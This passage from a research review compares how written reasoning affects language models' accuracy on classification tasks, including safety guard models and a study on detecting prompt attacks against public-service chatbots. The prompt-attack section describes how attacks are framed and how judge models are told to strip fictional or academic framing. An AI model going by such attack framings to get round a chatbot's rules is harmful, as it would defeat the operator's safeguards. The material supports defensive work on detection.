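Random corruption is also a mild form of noise because the errors partly cancel out, whereas human annotators tend to repeat their mistakes. If the people who label the forum's posts often overlook the "unless" clause, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to overlook it too.

Na acknowledges that the models are small and that the reasoning comes from one training recipe. The study doesn't cover models that reason at length at test time or use tools. The test sets may also be too easy for reasoning to help. LeanGuard matched the smaller GuardReasoner with inputs cut to 512 tokens, and Na notes that most of the benchmarks have short inputs or put the decisive content early. They mostly test whether a model can recognize generally harmful content, which is simpler than deciding whether a post falls under an exception in a particular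 forum's rules.

The reasoning text is also limited because it always supports the correct verdict. A guard model trained on it gets plenty of practice justifying labels, but perhaps very little correcting a wrong initial verdict.

### Letting the model find its own reasoning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need ready-made reasoning text. The model writes several responses to each training question, a simple rule rewards the ones with the right answer, and training makes those responses more likely. The model can develop whatever reasoning helps it answer correctly.

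Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, applied this method to image classification with Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters that reads both images and text. They used 11 datasets, with four training images per class. One version had to reason before it answered. The other had to answer directly and earned its reward only if its whole output matched the label. (The prompts and rewards therefore differed a little too.)

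The version without reasoning averaged 84.39 percent, and the version with reasoning averaged 81.25. The direct version was ahead on nine datasets, tied on one and behind on one, and about a third of the gap came from a single dataset of car models. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four of the datasets, where the gap was 4.6 points, compared with 7.4 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made training slower. Training on ImageNet took 1,587 minutes with reasoning and 94 without. Ordinary supervised training on labels averaged only 70.65 percent, so the training method mattered much more than whether the model reasoned.

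Reasoning can hurt even a model that is free to reason as it likes. Li and colleagues suspected that this happens because reasoning slows down learning, since the answer has to follow from a text that changes with every attempt. To test this, they trained a version that answers first and explains afterwards, so that the explanation can't affect the answer. They also gave the models trained to reason an empty reasoning section at test time, which forces an immediate answer. The table shows accuracy on spatial questions about images (CVBench), visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) and math problems with images (MathVista).

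| Model and task | Reasons, then answers | Same model, reasoning left empty | Trained to answer, then reason | Trained to answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, spatial | 70.4 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| 2B, puzzles | 52.5 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 70.9 |
| 2B, math | 44.9 | 41.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| 7B, spatial | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| 7B, puzzles | 66.6 | 76.9 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 7B, math | 64.6 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 59.1 |

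On the puzzles, the small model trained with reasoning text scores 18 points lower than the version trained only to answer. It recovers 10 of those points when its reasoning section is left empty at test time, so writing the reasoning caused that part of the loss. The other 8 points come from training, since both models then answer immediately and differ only in how they were trained. On spatial questions, by the same calculation, training accounts for about four fifths of the small model's loss.

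The answer-first results fit the suspicion about slow learning. On the four image classification datasets, the 7B model averaged 77.3 percent when it reasoned first, 80.9 when it answered first and 81.9 when it only answered. Putting the reasoning after the answer recovered most of the loss. Li and colleagues also asked the small reasoning models to answer directly, which lowered their accuracy on every image classification dataset they had trained on. The unfamiliar prompt may explain part of that drop, but there is no sign here that writing the reasoning at test time lowered accuracy.

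Math is the exception for the larger model, which scored 5.5 points higher on it with reasoning. The model trained to reason also beat the model trained only to answer, 61.2 to 59.1, when both had to answer immediately. Practice with reasoning may therefore have improved the weights, although these are single runs and the two-point difference could be chance.

The reasoning the models settled on was often poor. The 2B model often wrote something like "This is a photo of" followed by the class, which adds nothing. The 7B model wrote more substantial reasoning, but its final answer sometimes contradicted it. When asked about the texture of a fabric, for example, it ruled out "wrinkled" and a long list of other labels, concluded that the best description was "pleated", and then answered "wrinkled", which was correct. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right much more often than the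 answer in the reasoning. The reward checked only the final answer, so training did nothing to keep the reasoning consistent with it.

### Edited sentences and scanned documents

In *GenCLS++*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on text. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a sentence before and after an edit and asked it to name the type of edit. They chose this task because it seemed to need more reasoning than other classification tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, generated the reasoning for the training data.

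After supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and then reinforcement learning, the model scored 79.50 percent. When the supervised training before reinforcement learning used only labels, it scored 85.86 percent. He and colleagues conclude that classification works better without explicit reasoning, but their other results suggest that the loss of about 6 points came from starting with DeepSeek-R1's text rather than from writing reasoning at test time. The model trained first on labels alone still scored 85.64 percent when it gave a short reason before the label, and 84.60 percent when it thought at length first. Training on labels first, then on reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning avoided most of the loss, with a score of 84.04 percent.

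This result comes from one dataset. For the reasoning data, He et al. kept an example only if DeepSeek-R1 labeled it correctly all three times, which removes the hard cases. If the label-only model was trained on the full set, it had more examples to learn from, including harder ones.

In both this study and the one on images, the model's reasoning on classification became shorter during reinforcement learning, so the models could earn their rewards without long reasoning. A better kind of long reasoning might still have helped, but training can only reinforce the kinds of reasoning a model happens to produce.

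Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, trained two versions of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,600 scanned documents in 16 classes, such as letters, invoices and memos. One version learned from labels by supervised training. The other learned by reinforcement learning and was meant to reason before answering. On familiar kinds of documents, the label-only version scored 85.62 percent and the reasoning version scored 77.50 percent. Training the reasoning version had been unstable, and it sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning, which may explain part of the gap.

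The ranking reversed when Jungo and Fischer trained both versions on ten classes and tested them on the other six. The reasoning version got 78.65 percent right, and the label-only version got 43.23 percent. The label-only version had largely memorized its ten training classes. When a document belonged to one of those classes but the prompt listed only the six new ones, it still gave the old label 77 percent of the time.

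But these versions differ in training method as well as in reasoning. The model trained by reinforcement learning still got 58.33 percent on the new classes when its reasoning section was left empty, even though it then often broke the required format. Li and colleagues' image models allow a better comparison because they include reinforcement learning without reasoning. On classes absent from training, supervised training on labels averaged 70.73 percent, reinforcement learning with reasoning averaged 79.15 percent, and reinforcement learning without reasoning averaged 81.88 percent. The training method accounts for the whole advantage on new classes in that experiment, and probably for much of it in the document study.

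### Claims in grant abstracts

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) reports the largest benefit from reasoning text. It compares Llama 3.2 1B trained with and without reasoning in the targets on several tasks about scientific argument. In claim detection, the model reads the numbered sentences of a grant abstract and lists those that contain a verifiable claim. In evidence detection, it decides whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Evidence classification is the same task without the "neither" option. In stance detection, the model decides whether an author's reply agrees with a reviewer, disputes the point or makes no argument. The table gives accuracy after supervised training and after further reinforcement learning.

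| Task | Supervised, with reasoning | Supervised, labels only | Then reinforcement learning, with reasoning | Then reinforcement learning, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | 93.50 | 48.25 | 95.50 | 41.50 |
| Evidence detection | 95.00 | 97.50 | 99.50 | 74.50 |
| Evidence classification | 65.00 | 59.75 | 47.00 | 47.00 |
| Stance detection | 19.50 | 19.50 | 51.50 | 20.00 |

Claim detection scores fell by 45 points without reasoning, far more than any change in the guard model experiment. In stance detection, the two versions did not differ at first, but a gap of more than 30 points appeared after reinforcement learning. The two evidence tasks are less informative. In evidence detection, 98 percent of the test sentences neither support nor contradict the claim, so a model that always gives that answer scores 98 percent. In evidence classification, reasoning was slightly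 ahead on accuracy after supervised training, but after reinforcement learning the accuracies were equal and the label-only version had the higher F1.

How the reasoning was written matters for the claim detection result. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the correct answer and wrote two to four sentences to justify it. For claim detection, it was also instructed to include a one-line definition of a verifiable claim and the criteria for one. The model trained on reasoning was therefore trained to state the labeling rule repeatedly, while the label-only model had to infer the rule from lists of sentence numbers in only about 500 examples. In the forum's case, this would be like training one classifier on decisions that quote the cheat policy and another on the decisions alone. A fairer test of reasoning would put the definition in both models' prompts.

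The claim detection result may also be flawed. In the paper's appendix, the student model's sample prompt for this task still includes the line with the correct answer, whereas its sample prompts for the other tasks leave it out. This may be a mistake only in the appendix. But if the prompts in the experiment also contained that line, a model could do well by copying it, and the 45-point gap would not be evidence about reasoning. OpenAI's o3 reached 96 percent on claim detection with no extra training, which fits this explanation, though o3 may simply be good at the task.

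The flaw would not explain the stance result or the gain on a writing task, in which the model composes answers from passages of research papers. The sample prompt for the writing task doesn't contain the answer, and similarity to human answers fell from 86.85 to 43.43 without reasoning. However, the score would also fall by half if every second output were empty or unreadable. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona therefore have some evidence that reasoning text can help a small model, though their most striking result is the least reliable.

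### Naming cars, flowers and aircraft

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, studied classification among classes that look very similar, such as aircraft types or pet breeds. They again used Qwen2-VL-2B with four training images per class, but the model had to name the class without a list to choose from.

Supervised training on labels alone gave an average accuracy of 80.2 percent across four datasets. Adding reasoning written by GPT-4o to the training targets lowered the average to 72.0 percent. Most of the drop came from the car dataset, where accuracy fell from 80.0 to 52.3 percent. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on aircraft and stayed within half a point on flowers and pets, so the average drop of about 8 points overstates the effect on those three datasets.

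Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to control how much the model wrote, rewarding reasoning within a set length range. Accuracy fell steadily as they raised the range from 0–20 characters to 60–80. They call this the "Cost of Thinking" and argue that length is the key factor. But 80 characters is only about a dozen words, so the experiment compares very short reasoning with almost none and can't show how a long, careful comparison of two similar cars would affect accuracy.

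Zhu and colleagues got their best results from a system whose reasoning was limited to 10 characters. It averaged 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 85.2 for the same method with answers only. Ten characters is about two words, which hardly count as reasoning, so this small advantage is weak evidence that written steps help, though it does count against the idea that a reasoning format is harmful in itself. The length limit also seems to have helped on its own, since adding it to a simpler set of rewards raised accuracy from 76.3 to 78.5 percent on aircraft and from 86.8 to 87.5 on pets.

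### What separates the tasks

The number of dependent steps in a task explains some of these results. Recognizing a flower or a harmful request probably takes few such steps, and reasoning text helped little or made results worse on those tasks. Math takes more steps, and the 7B model did better at it with reasoning. Claim detection may lie in between, since the model has to judge every sentence in an abstract before it can give its list.

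The visual puzzles don't fit this pattern. They also take several steps, yet both sizes of model did much better without reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that the puzzles require visual thinking that is hard to put into words. Or the models may have learned regularities of the puzzle generator, because the same program produced the training and test puzzles. Maltoni and Ferrara's letter-counting transformer had found such a shortcut. Every version of Li and colleagues' models scored below 30 percent on a different collection of puzzles, so whatever they had learned did not carry over well.

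Model size affects whether reasoning helps, at least on math. On MathVista, reasoning lowered the 2B model's score by 4 points and raised the 7B model's by 5.5. When Li and colleagues let the models choose whether to reason, the 2B model stopped reasoning on math altogether, while the 7B model reasoned every time. A model must be able to write useful steps before it can benefit from them. The largest model in any of these training comparisons has 11 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them whether a frontier model would gain or lose from reasoning text in its training.

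The effect of reasoning quality is harder to assess because none of these studies varies it on its own. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rule out bad reasoning as the cause of the lower scores. But sound reasoning can still be poor training data for a 2B model. If GPT-4o writes that a car has a certain type of grille, the smaller model learns to produce such sentences whether or not it can detect the grille. At test time, it may make up a grille type and choose the wrong car.

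The supervised experiments also can't rule out a simpler explanation, that a model trained with reasoning text gets less practice at labeling than one trained without it, even if both go through the data equally often. Ordinary training counts every token of the target, and a reasoning text may have a hundred tokens while the label has one or two, so most of the training signal concerns the wording of the reasoning. Giving the label tokens more weight would test this. To test whether the quality of the reasoning matters, one could keep the model, task and labels fixed and compare training on reasoning from a teacher that knew the label with training on reasoning from one that had to work it out. Na has released the code and data splits for the guard models, so both tests would require fairly small changes to an existing experiment.

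## Accuracy of one model with reasoning switched on and off

Many current models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off, and researchers can ask almost any model to think step by step. The forum could therefore run one model twice on each post, once with reasoning and once without, and compare the labels. This is simpler than training two copies. The weights are the same both times, so a difference in accuracy comes from the written reasoning.

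An on/off test can't show how well the model would have done if its builders had trained it only on labels, because a model trained to reason may be worse at answering directly than one trained only on labels. On Li and colleagues' visual puzzles, the small model lost 18 points by learning to reason, but an on/off test would have shown only 10 of them.

### News topics, question types and sarcasm

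Guo and colleagues tested four small and five large models on five text datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt. In two fairly objective tasks, the models sorted news stories by topic and questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. In three more subjective tasks, they decided whether a sentence from a film review was positive, whether a tweet was ironic, and whether a tweet was sarcastic.

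The study compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning. The first two were plain chain of thought and self-consistency. The third, "bagging of cues", combines the verdicts of several independent fragments of reasoning. Tree of thoughts explores several branches and picks the most promising, and graph of thoughts also lets branches merge. Long chain of thought gives the model up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

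The table averages their results for the five large models. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The last column shows how many tokens GPT-5.2 used, as a multiple of what it used for direct answers.

| Strategy | Change on objective tasks | Change on subjective tasks | Tokens (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +0.9 | +0.2 | 2× |
| Self-consistency | +1.1 | +1.0 | 13× |
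| Bagging of cues | +1.2 | +0.2 | 4× |
| Tree of thoughts | −8.2 | −0.8 | 17× |
| Graph of thoughts | −1.2 | +0.7 | 18× |
| Long chain of thought | +0.7 | +2.6 | 4× |

Guo and colleagues say the simple methods typically improve large models' scores by 1 to 3 points, but the averages are at or below the bottom of that range. Tree of thoughts lowered scores the most. It cut GPT-4o mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0, and the label for one story, about wireless broadband in the Indian state of Kerala, changed from science and technology, which was correct, to world news. For GPT-5.2, long reasoning gave the largest average gain (1.7 points) at a fraction of the cost of the tree and graph methods.

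The averages for subjective tasks don't show how widely the models differ. On sarcasm, long reasoning raised Kimi K2's score by 12.5 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 10.3, but slightly lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max.

Some of the gain from reasoning on sarcasm detection may have little to do with understanding sarcasm. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, its accuracy on this two-label task was 32 percent, presumably because it labeled far too many tweets sarcastic. Reversing every answer would have given 68 percent, the same accuracy as long reasoning. A different threshold for calling a tweet sarcastic might have achieved much of the gain without extra computation.

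Labeled examples can also replace reasoning on some tasks. Four examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's direct score on news topics from 78.3 to 86.0, higher than its scores with a chain of thought, with or without examples. On irony, the examples helped less than a chain of thought did (60.7 against 66.1), and on question types they lowered the direct score by 3.5 points.

Other errors involve labeling conventions that cannot be worked out by reasoning. The dataset labels "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as a question about a human. One model chose that label when it answered directly, but after reasoning it chose "description", which is also defensible. The prompt listed the label names without defining them. A classifier trained on a few thousand labeled questions would have learned the convention.

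### More labels to choose from

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested whether reasoning helps more when there are more labels. Their study includes seven models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The table shows the average change in F1 from turning reasoning on, first with no examples in the prompt and then with the number of examples (up to 50) that worked best for each mode.

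| Dataset | Labels | Change, no examples | Change, best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews | 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Emotions in online comments | 27 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

The study is better known for a much worse result, a loss of 19.9 points on film reviews. That result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which have different weights. With a few examples in the prompt, R1's score rose from 78.0 to 99.3, the same as V3's. Since the examples closed the gap, it more likely came from R1 misinterpreting the task than from reasoning harming its accuracy.

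The average gain on emotions also overstates the typical improvement, because one model, Magistral, gained 16 points from a direct score of only 22.0. The smaller Qwen3-14B had a direct score of 36.1. Without Magistral, the average gain is 2.3 points.

Huang and Wang attribute the pattern to the number of labels, and the theory about splitting one large choice into smaller ones predicts a similar pattern. But the three datasets also differ in subject and style, and sarcasm detection produced some of the largest gains in the other study despite having only two labels. The number of labels may matter less than how much the label depends on weighing weak cues. Telling disappointment from sadness, for example, takes some weighing. On plainly positive film reviews, the reasoning models often listed minor flaws, which occasionally led them to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

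### Codes that a model has to know

Results on a medical task with hundreds of labels go against the idea that more labels favor reasoning. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) had models assign official codes to short German tumor diagnoses. For example, cancer in the middle lobe of the lung has the code C34.2, where C34 stands for the lung and bronchus and the 2 for the middle lobe.

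Reasoning made three Qwen3 models more than 100 times slower, at 7.9 to 37 seconds per question compared with 0.05 to 0.19 seconds for direct answers. With reasoning on, they often got fewer codes exactly right, though they did slightly better on the first three characters. Reasoning can help a model work out from an unusual description that the site is the lung, but the model can't deduce that the middle lobe has the number 2.

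Lenz and colleagues improved accuracy by training the codes into the models' weights. They fine-tuned the models on 518,116 short questions and answers from public catalogues, with no reasoning text. Qwen3-14B's exact accuracy on ICD-10, the main coding system, rose from 16.8 to 48.7 percent. The highest accuracy to expect was about 70 percent, because many of the descriptions left out details that the code depends on. The fine-tuned models beat the originals in nearly every comparison, both with reasoning on and with it off. Testing only the original models in the two modes would have missed this improvement.

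The comparison between the two modes is rougher than the one with fine-tuning. Reasoning was so slow that the researchers tested it on only a tenth of the 2,024 diagnoses. They also sampled the reasoning with some randomness, while direct answers always used the most likely token. Small differences in accuracy could therefore be noise, unlike the difference in speed.

### Detecting prompt attacks

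Prompt attacks are messages designed to make a chatbot break its rules. For *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) collected 770 harmless messages to Singapore's public service chatbots and generated 159 attacks. They had general-purpose models remove any fictional or academic framing, draft a verdict, criticize the draft and give a final verdict.

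With these instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite reached an F1 of 0.84. Qwen3Guard, a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model that outputs a label directly, reached 0.54, and two small encoders reached 0.23 and 0.35. Gemini took about 1.5 seconds per message, compared with 0.04 seconds for the encoders.

The models also differ in size and training, so this is weaker evidence for written reasoning than it looks. The judges' prompt also included detailed rules for what counts as an attack. Under these rules, for example, a request to identify phishing emails is fine, but a request to explain how phishing works is not, unless it shows some sign of a protective purpose. The benefit could come from these rules, the larger models or the reasoning. A clean test would give the same model the same rules and ask only for the verdict.

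The name of a setting can also be misleading. Le and colleagues turned internal reasoning off for all the judges, but the judges still wrote out their reasoning in their answers before giving a verdict.

### Sorting astronomical alerts

Among same-model comparisons, the strongest evidence for reasoning comes from astronomy. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,500 alerts from a telescope survey that looks for changes in the sky. Each alert includes a new image, an older reference image, the difference between the two, and some measurements. The model has to decide whether the cause is a supernova, a variable star, an active galactic nucleus (the bright center of a galaxy), an asteroid or a false detection.

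| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 44.3% | +9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.7% | 51.1% | +7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 26.7% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.3% | 8.4% | −13.9 |

The gains for the first three models are much larger than chance would explain. The smallest model's drop in accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning, because most of its answers reached the 20,000-token limit and only 317 of the 1,500 were readable.

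Nearly all of Opus 4.7's gain from reasoning came from asteroids, where its accuracy rose from 3 to 57 percent. To recognize an asteroid, a model has to combine several clues, such as an empty spot in the reference image and only one detection there in more than a thousand observations. GPT-5.4 already got 81 percent of the asteroids right without reasoning and improved on supernovae and false detections instead. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on some classes. Qwen3.5-397B rose from 17 to 81 percent on asteroids but fell from 57 to 18 percent on supernovae. So reasoning partly moved the boundaries between classes, which labeled examples might also have done.

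The labels came from a conventional image classifier trained for this task, and Chen and colleagues chose alerts on which it was confident. The accuracy scores therefore measure how often a general-purpose model agrees with a specialized model whose knowledge is in its weights. On a small sample, human experts agreed with the labels only 31 percent of the time, so the evidence shown may not be enough to classify many of the alerts. Because the classifier's labels count as correct, the benchmark can't show that a reasoning model would be a better choice than the classifier.

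### Small models and current ones

Much of the evidence against reasoning, including all the training experiments, comes from small models. If stronger models benefit more from reasoning, those results may be weak evidence about current systems.

The astronomy results suggest that stronger models gain more accuracy from reasoning. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 397-billion-parameter model gained 9 points, while the 35-billion one gained almost nothing. Similarly, the gain for Qwen3 models in the emotion study rose from 1.1 points at 4 billion parameters to 6.9 at 32 billion. The trend is less consistent across families, since GPT-5.4 was more accurate than Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on and off but gained less.

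Results on ordinary text classification don't follow this trend. In Guo and colleagues' results, long reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 66.4 percent with direct answers to 80.7 percent, a larger gain than for any of the large models. Most of the gain came from irony and sarcasm, where the small model's direct answers were less accurate than a coin toss. GPT-5.2's direct answers were much better, so it had less to gain. Guo and colleagues write that long reasoning barely helped Qwen3-8B, but the 80.4 percent they compare it with is the model's average with self-consistency.

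A stronger model writes more useful reasoning, but that reasoning seems to have less to add, because the model also gets more right in a single pass. On film reviews, where direct answers are already 95 to 98 percent correct, a bigger model has almost no room to benefit from reasoning. Findings that reasoning doesn't help on tasks like this probably hold for current models too. Results from small models are a poor guide to current ones when the label depends on several clues taken together. Recognizing an obviously harmful request is closer to classifying film reviews, while applying the forum's "unless" clause is probably closer to combining clues.

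### When a direct answer contains reasoning

All these comparisons assume that a model asked for a direct answer gives one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (November 2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues found that models often do not. They asked 29 open-weight models for the final answer alone, without any working. On math problems, 43 percent of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these contained a step of reasoning. Even when the prompt forbade working under any circumstances, the models answered at length a third of the time.

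The researchers therefore compared chain of thought with two baselines. For requested answers, they asked the model for the answer alone but didn't restrict its output. For forced answers, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens. On competition math, chain of thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers.

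A short calculation explains most of the difference. Let $C$ be the accuracy with chain of thought, $F$ the accuracy of forced answers and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are about as accurate as chain of thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, the accuracy of requested answers is

$$Q \approx wC + (1-w)F$$

and the measured gain is

$$C - Q \approx (1-w)(C-F)$$

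Qwen4-Max gave long "direct" answers to 79 percent of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of $0.21 \times 16.0 = 3.4$ points, close to the observed 2.7. The model had already done most of the reasoning in those answers.

The choice of baseline also affects whether stronger models appear to gain more from chain of thought. On competition math, each extra point of baseline accuracy went with a gain about 1.07 points larger when Ariel and colleagues used forced answers as the baseline, but only 0.03 points larger when they used requested ones. Switching the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

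That study tested models on math, logic and questions that combine several facts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text classification. Models reasoned unasked more often on harder math questions, so they may do it less on an easy task like labeling a film review. But 16 of the 20 published comparisons the researchers reviewed did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answers, and this problem affects the classification studies to different degrees.

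Guo and colleagues asked models for direct answers. Judging by their efficiency figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 375 tokens for each "direct" label on a film review, while Kimi K2 used about 10. Gemini probably reasoned in both conditions, which would help explain why reasoning did not seem to help it. Without Gemini, the average gain from long reasoning on subjective tasks rises from 2.6 to 3.4 points.

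The astronomy benchmark's prompt required every model to write its evidence, its interpretation and an alternative before the label, even with reasoning off. Opus 4.7 wrote 652 tokens per alert with reasoning off and 806 with it on. Its 11.7-point gain therefore measures the benefit of additional reasoning. The gain over answering with only a label could be larger or smaller.

This problem affects the other two studies less. Huang and Wang asked for the label before the explanation, so an explanation in the requested format came too late to change the label. Lenz and colleagues cut direct answers off after 20 tokens, which nearly forced the model to answer directly, so hidden reasoning can't explain why the reasoning mode failed to improve accuracy on exact codes. The training experiments with label-only copies also largely avoid the problem, because those models had learned to write only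 the label.

Forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply for it can change how the model answers. A forum that plans to ask for a label and accept whatever comes back should measure the gain from reasoning against answers requested the same way. It should also count the tokens, since it may be paying for reasoning it thinks it has turned off. For a model with open weights, researchers can restrict the output to the valid labels, as Ariel and colleagues did on their logic tasks. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off, so any comparison with direct answers depends on how the researcher obtains those answers.

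## When false alarms must be rare

The comparisons so far mostly used accuracy, which can hide what matters most to a platform whose messages are nearly all harmless. Suppose the forum receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and can tolerate a false positive rate of 1 percent, or 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless messages. At that rate, a classifier with 40.0 percent recall catches 40 of the harmful messages, and one with 13.8 percent recall catches about 14. Yet their accuracies are almost the same, at 98.4 and 98.1 percent.

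In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues found that one guard model's recall was 40.0 percent with reasoning off and 13.8 percent with reasoning on, even though reasoning raised its accuracy.

The accuracy figure uses the default threshold, at which the guard flags a message if "unsafe" is more likely than "safe". At that threshold, with reasoning on, the guard caught 76.9 percent of the harmful content but flagged 15.3 percent of the harmless content. In the forum's traffic, it would catch 77 harmful messages and raise about 1,500 false alarms.

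### Apple's comparison

Chegini and colleagues studied two tasks, safety detection on nine test sets and hallucination detection on six. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is safe. In hallucination detection, it reads a question, some retrieved passages and an answer, and decides whether the passages support the answer. A false alarm in hallucination detection makes the system rewrite a good answer while the user waits.

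They tested eleven models. Five were general-purpose Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three were 32-billion-parameter models trained to reason. The other three were fine-tuned for the tasks: a Llama 3 8B trained on the GuardReasoner data, and two versions of Lynx, a hallucination detector.

A strict threshold requires a score for each message. To get one, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves, up to the point where the label comes next, and read the probabilities of the two possible labels:

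$$s = \frac{P(\text{Unsafe})}{P(\text{Unsafe}) + P(\text{Safe})}$$

With reasoning on, the model finished its reasoning before giving a label, and with reasoning off, it gave the label immediately, so the direct answers could not contain unrequested reasoning. The researchers then raised the threshold until at most 1 percent of the harmless examples scored above it, and measured recall at that threshold.

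| Model and task | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false positives, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
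| K2-Think, hallucination | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

Counting each model once per task gives 19 comparisons. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of them and lowered average recall at 1 percent in all 19, though sometimes only slightly.

The false positive rate below which reasoning hurts depends on the task. On hallucination detection, QwQ-32B did about equally well with and without reasoning at a false positive rate of 3 percent, and better with reasoning at 5 percent. On safety classification, reasoning lowered the fine-tuned guard's recall even at 5 percent, from 62.6 to 46.0 percent. At 0.1 percent, recall fell from 19.8 to 3.7 percent with reasoning.

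Results on any single test set are less certain than these averages. If a set has 500 harmless examples, five of them determine the 1 percent threshold, and a few wrong labels could change recall a lot.

### How scores move to the extremes

Chegini and colleagues examined how false alarms arise by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the score at that point. In one example, Llama 3 8B initially gave a harmless message a 9 percent probability of being unsafe, and this climbed to 99 percent as the reasoning went on. Average scores for false alarms rose similarly for several models and on both tasks. Some of that rise is inevitable, because a message only counts as a false alarm if its final score is above 50 percent.

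The distribution of all the scores is better evidence. With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of its mistakes. With reasoning off, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the mistakes tended to have less extreme scores.

Reasoning can reduce the number of false alarms and still make it harder to meet a strict limit on them without missing harmful messages. Answering directly, Llama 3 8B flagged 1,095 harmless examples as unsafe. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those but flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453. If the remaining false alarms score 0.99, the threshold has to be above 0.99 to exclude them, and many harmful messages will fall below it too.

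The scores are extreme partly because each one is $p(y\mid x,r)$ for the one text the model wrote, not the average over all the texts it might have written. For the cheating post that average was 0.72, but a single text gives either 0.98 or 0.10. This borderline post therefore usually gets the same score as a blatant violation.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found direct evidence that reasoning can make an answer's probability less informative in models that answer questions about images. The reasoning has often already stated the answer, so the probability mostly reflects agreement with the model's own text. They scored how well that probability ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). On 3,900 questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, the score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Replacing each mention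 of the answer with a placeholder raised the score to 0.48, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

The model became more confident both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. The length of the reasoning is not itself the cause, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

The same narrowing happens when language models grade text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models rate chatbot responses from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of every rating. In all the settings they measured, the ratings were less spread out when the model wrote an explanation first. When Llama-3.1-8B rated one response at a time, removing the explanation raised accuracy by 2.6 points with the most likely rating and by 6.6 points with the average rating. The average gained more because it depends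 on how probability is spread across the ratings, and the explanation had removed most of that spread. Reasoning usually helped, however, when models had to choose the better of two responses outright.

CovidQA, a set of hallucination tests about COVID-19, is an exception to the Apple results. QwQ-32B's recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate was 70.6 percent with reasoning and 26.6 percent without. At the default threshold, its reasoning produced false alarms on only 2.4 percent of the supported answers, so the threshold didn't have to move far. Extreme scores do less harm when few of them are wrong. The other two models trained to reason also did much better with reasoning on this set, but both Lynx detectors did worse.

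### Why rescaling the scores cannot help

Na ran a similar test on LeanGuard, the small encoder trained only on labels. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 44.8 percent of harmful content, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1 percent. In the forum's traffic, LeanGuard would catch about 45 harmful messages and the reasoning guard about 10. The two guards differ in architecture and pretraining, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Na's controlled comparison covers only accuracy at the default threshold.

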